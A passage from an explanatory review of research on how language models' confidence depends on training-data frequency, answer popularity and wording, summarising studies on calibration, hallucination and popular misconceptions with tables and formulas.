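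*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relation between one-off facts, miscalibration and invented statements. The size of the effect varied considerably with the model and the data, so the researchers relied only on its general direction. The framework also does not consider whether a statement is true in the ordinary sense. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in this framework is anything the source of the documents could produce, including a myth that is common in the source.

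This matters for the probability-based rule for disputed answers. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. If confidence is measured by how often an answer repeats, guesses that vary like this have low confidence, so a model following the rule would give them up. A popular myth would get a high probability each time, so the model would defend it. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic, though a model may still get these wrong for other reasons.

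### When the right answer is improbable text

The pull of probable text can affect tasks with only one right answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

When a model decodes a cipher, the first factor should determine the answer, since only one message fits the coded text. If the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several messages seem possible, and the second factor makes it more likely to choose a message that is common as text.

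To test this, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make the sentences more improbable still. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, got these results:

| Task | Accuracy with probable answers | Accuracy with improbable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places | 51% | 13% |
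| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |

The mistakes often made the text more ordinary. When the coded message ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own". Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 sorted words with 80% accuracy in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse alphabetical order, which appears about 150 times less often in web text. It sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which are about equally common.

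A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning when the right answer was improbable. Task frequency had less effect, and affected accuracy mainly on harder versions, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes similar behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, another early reasoning model, which decoded a cipher correctly but repeatedly questioned its answer because the output "does not make sense in English".

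These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The experiments also measured accuracy, not confidence. They still show that improbable wording can make a model less likely to produce a right answer, even when nobody disputes the facts. The effect was smaller in early reasoning models but still present.

### What post-training changes

Post-training adds other pressures. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write those with high rewards. Developers usually add a KL penalty for moving too far from the base model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a redistribution of probability within the pretrained distribution. The standard solution for a reward *r* and a penalty of strength *β* shows how:

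$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the Great Wall example with *β* = 0.5, a reward of 1 for the truth and 0 for the myth raises the truth's probability from 0.30 to 0.76. If the people who set the rewards believe the myth and reward it instead, its probability rises from 0.70 to about 0.95. If the truth had started at 0.01 because few people ever wrote it, rewarding the truth would raise its probability only to about 0.07. Frequency in the pretraining text thus remains the starting point, and the rewards determine which way the probabilities move.

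*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mostly sharpens the base model's distribution. It also proves that, in the worst case, a large improvement on the base model may need exponentially many reward queries. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can systematically raise a model's confidence because the model represents different texts in similar ways. A high probability after post-training can therefore be partly a result of the training method.

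Grading can also encourage confident guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With *t* = 0.9, the penalty would be nine points.

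Post-training usually worsens calibration. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions found good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, where post-trained versions were not reliably calibrated however they answered. Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step, as the theory predicts, because a model cannot easily predict an answer before working it out. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) adds that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to a question's phrasing than the base version. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) argues that standard training will keep damaging calibration, even where accuracy improves, until developers measure calibration.

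A model can make fewer errors while its calibration gets worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so the model can assign the myth a lower probability even as its probabilities become harder to interpret. A poorly calibrated model can also still give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, so the probability-based rule could still work with a higher threshold.

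The damage also depends on the reward. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses differences in the model's own token probabilities as the reward and reports better calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with no loss of accuracy. But the method uses no human labels, so if the base model gives a myth a high probability, the reward contains no outside evidence against it.

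## Are models more confident in popular answers even when these are wrong?

Because training teaches models to assign higher probability to frequent text, a model could be confident in a wrong answer just because the answer is well known. Researchers have found this pattern in questions about films and songs, but its strength varies widely between models and it nearly disappears on some topics. The evidence that confidence rises with an answer's popularity is stronger than the evidence that it rises above the model's actual accuracy.

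The older research is about accuracy. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its correct answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on the questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run. Questions with few relevant documents do not seem to have been harder in themselves, since human annotators given the background text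 did best on those.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and wrote 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 was right 19% of the time, barely better than a far smaller model at 15%. When a type of question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a question about colour, so a model can give a popular answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

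None of this shows that confidence is misplaced. BLOOM would have been perfectly calibrated if its confidence had been 25% on the rare questions and 55% on the common ones. *ComparisonQA* (2024) found that models were both more accurate and less uncertain on frequent knowledge. In *I-CALM* (2026), two models, including GPT-5 mini, made fewer errors and were better calibrated on common facts than on rare ones. Familiarity with a question is usually a good reason for confidence, but familiarity is more likely to mislead when it comes from a wrong answer.

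### Confidence in wrong answers

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, therefore measured the popularity of the answer a model actually gives. They used three sets of questions that Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues had built in 2023 from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The questions ask who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and in which city a basketball player was born (13,309). For each question, Ni and colleagues recorded:

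- question popularity, the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the film, song or player;
- answer popularity, the same number for the director, performer or city that the model named;
- co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both.

The six models were ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5), Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. The researchers left Qwen2.5 out of the basketball analysis because it got fewer than 8% of those questions right.

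The popularity measures overlap, since famous directors tend to make famous films and more documents mention both. To separate them, Ni and colleagues used partial Spearman correlations, which work on ranks. Take *x* as the measure of interest, *y* as confidence and *Z* as the ranks of the other two measures. A linear regression predicts the ranks of *x* and of *y* from *Z*, and the partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between what is left over:

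$$\rho_{xy \cdot Z} = \text{corr}\bigl(\text{rank}(x) - Z\hat{\beta}_x,\; \text{rank}(y) - Z\hat{\beta}_y\bigr)$$

A positive value for co-occurrence means that confidence tends to be higher when Wikipedia mentions the subject and the answer together more often, among questions and answers of similar popularity. For wrong answers only, the results were:

| | Films: co-occurrence | Films: answer popularity | Songs: co-occurrence | Songs: answer popularity | Birthplaces: co-occurrence | Birthplaces: answer popularity |
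|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.499 | −0.112 | +0.656 | −0.014 | +0.040 | −0.100 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.267 | +0.186 | +0.458 | +0.012 | −0.102 | −0.016 |
| Qwen2 7B | +0.179 | +0.263 | +0.140 | +0.105 | −0.024 | +0.099 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.195 | +0.310 | +0.221 | +0.205 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.219 | +0.262 | +0.253 | +0.168 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.229 | +0.242 | +0.237 | +0.194 | – | – |

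On films and songs, every model was more confident in wrong answers that co-occurred more often with the subject. The size of this effect varied widely. A correlation of 0.656 accounts for about 43% of the variation in the adjusted ranks, while the correlations of about 0.2 typical of the Qwen models account for about 4%. The popularity of the answer itself had a less consistent effect, and for ChatGPT its correlation with confidence was slightly negative on all three topics. Larger Qwen2.5 models showed about the same co-occurrence effect as smaller ones.

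For questions about players' birthplaces, co-occurrence and answer popularity had almost no relation to confidence in wrong answers. The player's popularity had a slightly stronger relation, with correlations of about 0.16. Ni and colleagues suggest that there was too little variation to detect an effect, because Wikipedia rarely mentions a player and a city together and the models mostly named large, famous cities. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

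The study's confidence measure may also contribute to the effect of answer popularity. Ni and colleagues average the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a name that is easy to complete gets a higher score, as "Alexander Graham Bell" did. After "Steven", a model may give "Spielberg" a very high probability, while an obscure director's surname is hard to predict even from the first name. The average can then be higher for Spielberg even when the model is equally unsure who directed the film. This is less of a problem for the co-occurrence results, because that analysis holds the name's popularity fixed.

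### Whether the errors are more popular than the truth

The study's title suggests that models give popular wrong answers when the correct answer is obscure. This is clearest for birthplaces, where 69% to 79% of the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the correct city. ChatGPT's median wrong city had articles in 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the true birthplace. ChatGPT also kept naming the same cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct.

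Films and songs give much weaker support. The open models' wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones in 44% to 64% of cases, close to the 50% one might expect if fame did not affect which wrong names they picked. For ChatGPT on films, the median wrong director had articles in 5 language editions and the median correct one in 21. These medians are evidence against the headline finding, but ChatGPT answered 94% of the film questions correctly, so they come from only 828 errors, which may be unusual. The co-occurrence counts are also evidence against it, since only 5% to 16% of the open models' wrong answers on films and songs co-occurred with the subject more often than the correct answer did.

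The evidence for the two parts of the argument therefore comes from different topics. Models gave popular wrong answers about birthplaces, but the popularity of those answers hardly affected the models' confidence. For films and songs, confidence in wrong answers rose with co-occurrence, but those answers were often no more popular than the correct ones.

### Whether confidence follows popularity too closely

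A perfectly calibrated model can still show a positive correlation between popularity and confidence among its wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 popular answers at 90% confidence, of which 900 are right, and 1,000 obscure answers at 40% confidence, of which 400 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its 100 wrong popular answers have 90% confidence, while its 600 wrong obscure answers have 40%.

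Testing whether a model trusts popular answers too much requires comparing popular and less popular answers that have the same confidence. Popularity has too much influence on confidence if the popular answers are right less often, and too little if they are right more often. Ni and colleagues report a similar comparison for the open models. They sorted answers into four groups by confidence and compared the right and wrong answers within each group.

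Right answers nearly always had higher co-occurrence than wrong ones with similar confidence. On films, the average difference ranged from about 10 documents in the least confident group to 16 in the most confident. On birthplaces, where there are few documents to count, the differences were only 2 to 4. Confidence rises with co-occurrence, but these models still seem to underweight it.

Results for the popularity of the answer itself are more mixed. On films, Llama 3 8B's right answers were less popular than its wrong ones in three of the four groups, by 6 to 13 language editions, as one would expect if the model were overconfident when naming famous directors. Qwen2 7B showed the same pattern in all four groups, but the Qwen2.5 models mostly did not. On songs and birthplaces, right answers were usually more popular than wrong ones. The groups are broad, so right answers may also have had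 somewhat higher confidence within each group, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

### Correcting confidence with popularity

Ni and colleagues used popularity to correct the models' confidence. For each model and topic, they trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that an answer was right from the model's confidence in it and the popularity measures. They trained each network on half of the model's answers, labelled as right or wrong, and tested it on the other half. If a model was right on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of the questions, they first discarded answers until half of those remaining were right.

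The results, averaged over topics and models, look impressive, but most of the improvement in calibration does not come from popularity. This is clear from a comparison with isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts the confidence scores without changing their order and uses no other information. The last column shows how often a single cut-off on the score correctly separated right answers from wrong ones:

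| Confidence score | Mean confidence in wrong answers | Calibration error (ECE) | Answers sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.765 | 0.356 | 77.1% |
| Token probability after isotonic regression | 0.305 | 0.038 | 77.1% |
| Token probability with all three popularity measures | 0.254 | 0.050 | 83.7% |

Isotonic regression alone produces about 90% of the fall in confidence in wrong answers, and a slightly lower calibration error than the popularity method. The models were so overconfident that lowering all their scores helped a great deal. For example, Qwen2.5 7B had an average confidence of 75% on films but was right 21% of the time.

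Popularity mainly improves discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. When Ni and colleagues gave the same network only the model's confidence, its calibration error was 0.052 and its AUROC was 0.840. Adding co-occurrence left the calibration error almost unchanged at 0.050 but raised the AUROC to 0.877. Co-occurrence alone sorted 87.6% of answers about films correctly, compared with 81.9% for the model's confidence, but it sorted 62.0% of answers about birthplaces correctly, compared with 68.7% for confidence.

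One likely reason is that counting co-occurrences on Wikipedia comes close to looking up the answer. A film's article normally names its director. For the open models, the median right answer on films appeared together with the film in 11 to 24 documents, and the median wrong answer in one or none. The correction can lower confidence in a wrong director because Wikipedia never mentions that person alongside the film. It would probably do much less against a widely repeated mistake, since documents that repeat or debunk the mistake mention the wrong answer alongside the subject of the question. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the popularity measures, the share of answers sorted correctly rose only from 77.1% to 79.0%, which also suggests that the outside information matters.

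The improvement in discrimination partly transfers to new models and topics. Ni and colleagues tested this with the original mix of right and wrong answers. Adding co-occurrence raised the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.861 when they trained the network on one model and applied it to another, and from 0.828 to 0.845 when they trained it on one topic and applied it to another. Calibration transferred less well. The calibration error of the network with co-occurrence was 0.041 when training and testing used the same model and topic, but 0.106 across models and 0.147 across topics. Across topics, its error was slightly higher than that of the network that used confidence alone. A developer who wanted well-calibrated percentages would need labelled answers from the same model and topic.

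### Counts from real training data

Ni and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they could not count how often a model saw an answer. Wikipedia is a reasonable substitute for some purposes. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question and found that the counts in Wikipedia had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with those in four collections of training text. But they counted documents for correct answers, and Ni and colleagues also need counts for wrong ones, which may be common on web forums but absent from Wikipedia. The comparison also does not cover language editions, which are a different measure of popularity.

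The study is also correlational. Researchers could test causation with an experiment like the one on accuracy, by removing documents that link a film to the wrong director and checking whether the model's confidence in that director falls. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and all the questions ask for a single name.

Several studies from 2025 use models with public training data, though none repeats Ni and colleagues' analysis of confidence. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) comes closest to a direct test of errors. It examines phrases in prompts that trigger a particular wrong output from OLMo-7B, an open model trained on about 400 million documents. The researchers compared how reliably the model reproduces the error with how often training documents containing the phrase also contain the wrong output. They present the results as evidence that the model's false associations come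 from associations in its training data. Researchers who measure confidence by sampling treat a repeated answer as a confident one, so this supports a link between frequency in the training data and confidence in errors.

Raw frequency is a much poorer guide to whether an answer is right. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, searched the RedPajama models' 1.3 trillion tokens of training data for word sequences from questions and answers. The model's average log-probability for its answer predicted errors better than any of the counts. When the model answered without a passage to read, the frequency of the question's wording predicted errors with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Very frequent answers were often wrong, which the researchers attributed to memorised or formulaic text. Below a certain frequency the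 relation reversed, and more frequent answers were more likely to be right.

Adding the counts to log-probability raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of trivia questions. On a harder set, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but results varied widely between runs. It makes sense that Ni and colleagues got stronger results with co-occurrence, because how often "Florence" appears in a corpus has little to do with Dante. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that counts of the question's subject or the answer alone did not predict accuracy when the two rarely appeared together.

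Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, counted names in the 4-trillion-token corpus of the OLMo-2 models to decide when a model should look something up. They compared this approach with methods that rely on the model's own uncertainty, such as FLARE, which retrieves documents when the model gives a token a low probability. FLARE answered 33.8% of questions correctly when the names in the question appeared 501 to 1,000 times on average, but 27.8% when they appeared more than 5,000 times. Min and colleagues suggest that the model was overconfident about familiar names and so did not look things up.

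Their own figures fit this explanation poorly. FLARE retrieved more often for the most familiar names, 1.37 times per question compared with 0.89. Accuracy without retrieval was also lower for these names, at 25.9% compared with 29.6%, so the questions may have been harder. The two groups had only 71 and 108 questions, so the drop in accuracy could also be partly chance.

Min and colleagues' error analysis better shows where frequency stops being useful. They took 200 incorrect predictions on each of two benchmarks and had another model mark the false sentences. About half of those sentences linked names that never occurred near each other in the training corpus, so frequent pairing can't explain them. About a third linked names that did occur together but gave the wrong relation between them, as when a model names a film's producer as its director. For these errors, a high co-occurrence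 count would support the wrong answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) makes the related point that frequency helps explain which facts a model recalls, but not why a model that can recall the relevant facts gives the wrong name when the prompt contains more detail.

Familiarity with the subject of a question can also affect whether a model answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified internal signals in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, that respond to known or unknown names. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal, the smallest version refused almost every question, and in one example the model refused a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal slightly reduced refusals and in one case led the model to invent an answer. Unlike the evidence from Ni and colleagues, this evidence is causal, but it concerns whether the model answers,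 not the probability of the answer.

*HalluLens* (2025) tested models with questions about made-up businesses and events in real places. Models were most likely to accept these as real when the place was moderately common in text, so greater familiarity does not always make such errors more likely. The paper suggests that a model can detect that it has little information about a rare place and has enough about a common one to reject the invention, but is uncertain how much it has about places in between.

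All the confidence scores in Ni and colleagues' main analysis come from token probabilities, but confidence that a model states in words may depend on other parts of its training. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared the estimated influence of two kinds of training text on a model's stated confidence. For each answer, they retrieved ten texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score. They checked which texts would change the model's parameters in the direction most similar to the change the stated confidence would produce.

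Xia and colleagues compared how often training texts about the question influenced a model's stated confidence more than texts about confidence did, and how often the reverse was true. The ratio was 0.78 in OLMo2-13B and 1.42 in the smaller OLMo2-7B, so the larger model relied more on generic language about confidence. Across the models, texts about the question had more influence when the answer was right. The influence estimates are noisy, and Xia and colleagues did not count how often each fact appeared. Their results still suggest that a model can state high confidence partly because it has learned how people write about confidence, whether or not the answer is popular.

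## How much does wording change a model's confidence?

Rewording an answer changes the probability a model gives it without changing how popular the answer is. Confidence can change with the instruction before an answer, the phrasing of the answer and the phrasing of the question. Researchers have varied each of these directly, so there is some causal evidence for all three. The evidence is strongest for instructions, where Kim and Kang changed only the text before a fixed answer, and weakest for questions.

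### Several wordings for one answer

A model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and several strings can have the same meaning. Suppose a user describes some tracks in the snow and asks which wild cat made them. The model gives a probability of 0.1 to each of "puma", "cougar", "mountain lion", "panther" and "catamount", which are all names for the same animal. It gives 0.3 to "bobcat" and the remaining 0.2 to other answers. The puma has a total probability of 0.5, but a model that always writes the most probable string will answer "bobcat".

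Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

Like the subtraction in the Bell example, their remedy corrects an answer's score for how probable the answer is without the question. With the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier set.

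Holtzman and colleagues also built a test that removes the competition. In the original version, the model completes "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so a trivial change to the time made the answer roughly 55 times less probable. The reversed version starts with one of the reasons and scores the same words, "the bar closed", whichever reason comes first. Those words had a log-probability of about −12 after both "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM".

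But reversing the whole test did not consistently raise scores. When the most probable option counted as the model's answer, only four of the eight models did better on the reversed version, and the largest scored 83.6%, down from 85.2% on the original. Competition clearly affects the probability of individual answers, but this test doesn't show that it causes many errors.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition could change a model's choice. Suppose a multiple-choice test offers only "catamount" (0.1) and "bobcat" (0.3). The other 0.6 of the probability is on strings that are not among the options, and if enough of it belongs to other names for the puma, it could overturn the bobcat's lead of 0.2. If the two options had probabilities of 0.35 and 0.55, the remaining 0.1 would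 be too small. In general, competition can't affect the choice when

$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid x) < P(\ell_1 \mid x) - P(\ell_2 \mid x)$$

where the sum covers all the options and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two most probable ones. Listing the options in the prompt and adding two worked examples moved most of the probability onto the options. In models trained to follow instructions, competition could then have affected at most 5% of the answers. Accuracy did not always improve, and in some base models it fell, so wrong answers must usually have had other causes.

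When a model answers freely, no list of options fixes the wording, so the probability of a right answer can be split among several phrasings. In one example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The first tokens of its various names had a combined probability of 0.501, mostly from "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). The model instead began with "Mos", which had a higher probability (0.312) than any one of those tokens.

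In 16% to 47% of wrong answers across nine instruction-tuned models, the model had still given the first tokens of the right answer a combined probability of at least 0.2. The share was higher in larger models. These figures probably overstate how often the model favoured the right answer, because in about 80% of these cases it wrote a correct first token and then continued wrongly, as with "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is consistent with either name.

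The model started with a different token in only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers. In most of these cases in the larger instruction-tuned models, one wording had most of the right answer's probability but a wrong token had even more, so split wording was not the cause. Competition between wordings therefore seems to explain few of the errors that large assistants make.

### The instruction before the answer

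Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model first answered under a prompt that asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed and measured the answer's token score after different text:

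| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question, with "Answer:" at the end of the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The full prompt that produced the answer, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

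The token scores' discrimination rose from 0.568, not far above chance, to 0.757, with increases in all 20 combinations. The instruction therefore changed how the answers ranked as well as raising the scores overall. The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. A researcher who measured token scores after the bare question would conclude that models judge their answers better in words, while one who used the full prompt would conclude that token scores are better.

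Most of the improvement came from the instruction to give a short guess. In one series of edits, adding the request for a probability changed the AUROC by only −0.002. One likely reason is that a chat model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a name on its own improbable however sure the model is of the fact. Kim and Kang's results on multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. Both prompts included an instruction to reply with a single letter, and the AUROC changed by only 0.043 on average.

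The full prompt had an advantage because the model had chosen its answer under that prompt. To test how much this mattered, Kim and Kang repeated the comparison with answers the models had given under the short-guess instruction. The AUROC for these answers was 0.573 after the bare question, 0.730 after the full prompt and 0.775 after the short-guess instruction. So scoring an answer in its original context helps, but most of the gain over the bare question remains without it. The effect also appeared in larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was less consistent in base models, where the AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations.

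A threshold for the probability-based rule is therefore only valid for one prompt. The mean score after the bare question was 0.149, so at most about 21% of answers could have scored 0.7 or more. After the full prompt, the mean was above 0.7. A model with a threshold of 0.7 would abandon most of its answers after the bare question but keep many of the same answers after the full prompt.

### The wording of the answer

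Kim and Kang also kept the full prompt fixed and varied the answer. When a model answered correctly, its own answer had a mean token score of 0.833, while the reference answer from the question set had 0.460. The two answers had the same meaning and were sometimes identical strings, so the effect of different wording must be larger than the difference between these averages.

Stated confidence depended on wording too. Kim and Kang supplied models with answers to trivia questions that had several accepted answers, and compared confidence in the standard form with confidence in the first listed alternative. Models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence on average, although both were correct. The gap was 0.152 where the two strings differed and practically zero where they were the same. The effect ranged from 0.030 in Llama 3 8B to 0.225 in Qwen3.5-9B.

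Whether an answer was correct affected confidence less than its wording did. Across all four sets of questions, the reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two received equal confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. On the trivia questions, the reference answer received 0.074 more confidence than the wrong answer when it was in its standard form. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form, it received 0.019 less.

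The models gave answers taken from unrelated questions an average confidence of only 0.183. They could detect answers of the wrong kind, but were poor at distinguishing right answers from plausible mistakes. Stated confidence also slightly favoured the model's own wrong answers, which may be related to models' preference for their own text.

The comparison of standard and alternative forms changed only the supplied string, so it is causal evidence that an answer's wording affects stated confidence. Whether familiarity is the reason is less clear. The standard form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases and the alternative in 18%, so the model would usually have written the standard form. But the standard form may also have been clearer or more complete.

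### The wording of a question or claim

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether models still distinguish true statements from false ones when the wording is unfamiliar. They added typos to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then used P(True) and probes to measure how well the models distinguished true from false. Probes are small classifiers that predict whether a statement is true from a model's internal activations.

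On simple statements in their original wording, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with every method. AUROC fell as changes to the statements raised their perplexity, and it fell fastest for P(True). The pattern held across four model families and four question sets. It also appeared when the researchers kept only questions the model had answered correctly in the ordinary format, so missing knowledge can't fully explain it.

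This is causal evidence that rewording a claim can make it harder for a model to judge. It is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity is the reason, because typos and machine translation can damage the meaning, and one of the changes, negation, reverses a statement's truth. Haller and colleagues did confirm, in a model with public training data, that perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that data. However, they reworded whole statements, or questions joined to a candidate answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the question's wording.

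Unfamiliar wording would not change discrimination if it lowered every score by the same amount, and something close to this happens with grammar. For *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) generated 67,000 pairs of sentences at each of three levels of word frequency. Each pair had one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical sentence. For example, "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical, but replacing "lugged" with "lolled" makes it ungrammatical. The probability of the grammatical sentences fell steadily as the words became rarer. But the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence was more probable fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common words and the rarest.

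Both sentences in a pair contained rare words, so most of the effect of those words cancelled out. The declines were largest where the contrast depended on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object. Factual questions may be closer to these cases, since they also depend on specific knowledge, but White and Arase did not test them.

### Phrases in the model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so their own text becomes part of the context. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases in this reasoning that go with high or low confidence. Nine models answered 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each piece of reasoning, the researchers added "So, the answer is" and measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to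 the option it chose. They then used regression to predict this confidence from how often phrases of one to five words appeared, and a separate regression to predict whether the answer was right.

These are some of the single words with the strongest links to confidence in three of the models. R1 Qwen and R1 Llama are versions of Qwen and Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and Nemotron is a reasoning model from Nvidia:

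| Model | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | "looking", "option", "answer" | "consider", "perhaps", "stuck" |
| R1 Llama | "corresponds", "wait", "sure" | "listed", "perhaps", "mistake" |
| Nemotron | "final", "answer", "correct" | "alternatively", "mistake", "perhaps" |

Most of the phrases linked to confidence had a coefficient of zero in the regression for accuracy. A phrase like "looking" may therefore go with higher confidence without making a right answer more likely. But this kind of regression can also give a phrase a zero because it overlaps with others, so a zero doesn't prove that the phrase is unrelated to accuracy. In Nemotron, expressions of doubt such as "alternatively" and "perhaps" went with lower accuracy as well as lower confidence. The same word could also have opposite links in different models, as "correct" did in Nemotron and Phi-4.

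Ozaki and colleagues tested whether certain phrases cause overconfidence by telling each model either to avoid or to use the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. Avoiding them reduced calibration error in seven of the nine models. Using them also reduced it in five models, although it should have increased if the phrases cause overconfidence. Avoiding the phrases also reduced R1 Llama's accuracy from 62.0% to 25.1%, close to guessing on questions with four options. The researchers conclude that the phrases cause overconfidence, but adding any new instruction could equally have produced these results.

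### A correct challenge in unusual words

Suppose the model in the wild cat example answers "bobcat" and the user replies that it was a catamount, which is another name for the puma. If the model compares the two strings, it will keep its answer, because "bobcat" has a probability of 0.3 and "catamount" only 0.1. If it instead added up the probabilities of all the names for each animal, it would favor the puma by 0.5 to 0.3. If the user had said "painter", an old regional name for the puma, the string's probability might have been 0.001, even though the tracks in the snow would be the same.

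A model may therefore assign a low probability to a correct challenge just because it is worded unusually. This is an inference from experiments on single questions and statements. Kim and Kang did not test conversations with several turns, and Haller and colleagues did not test disagreements. In a real dispute, the user's objection also becomes part of the text before the answer. That alone could raise or lower the original answer's token score, so a threshold that worked for first answers may not work after a challenge.

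A developer could reduce the problem by having the model restate both answers in equally plain words before comparing them, or by adding up the probabilities of different wordings of each answer. White and Arase's results suggest that matching the wording would remove much of the penalty for rare words, but nobody in these studies tried it on disputed facts. Neither method would help if the model gave most of its probability to names for the wrong animal.

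## Do models still assert popular misconceptions with confidence?

Matching the wording of two disputed answers does not help when the false one is more probable because more people believe it. Language models in 2021 repeated many popular myths. Newer models do much better on the standard test of such myths, but the test has become a poor measure. The clearest remaining errors concern medical advice that has changed, and there is little direct evidence of how confident the strongest current models are when they make these errors.

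### TruthfulQA in 2021

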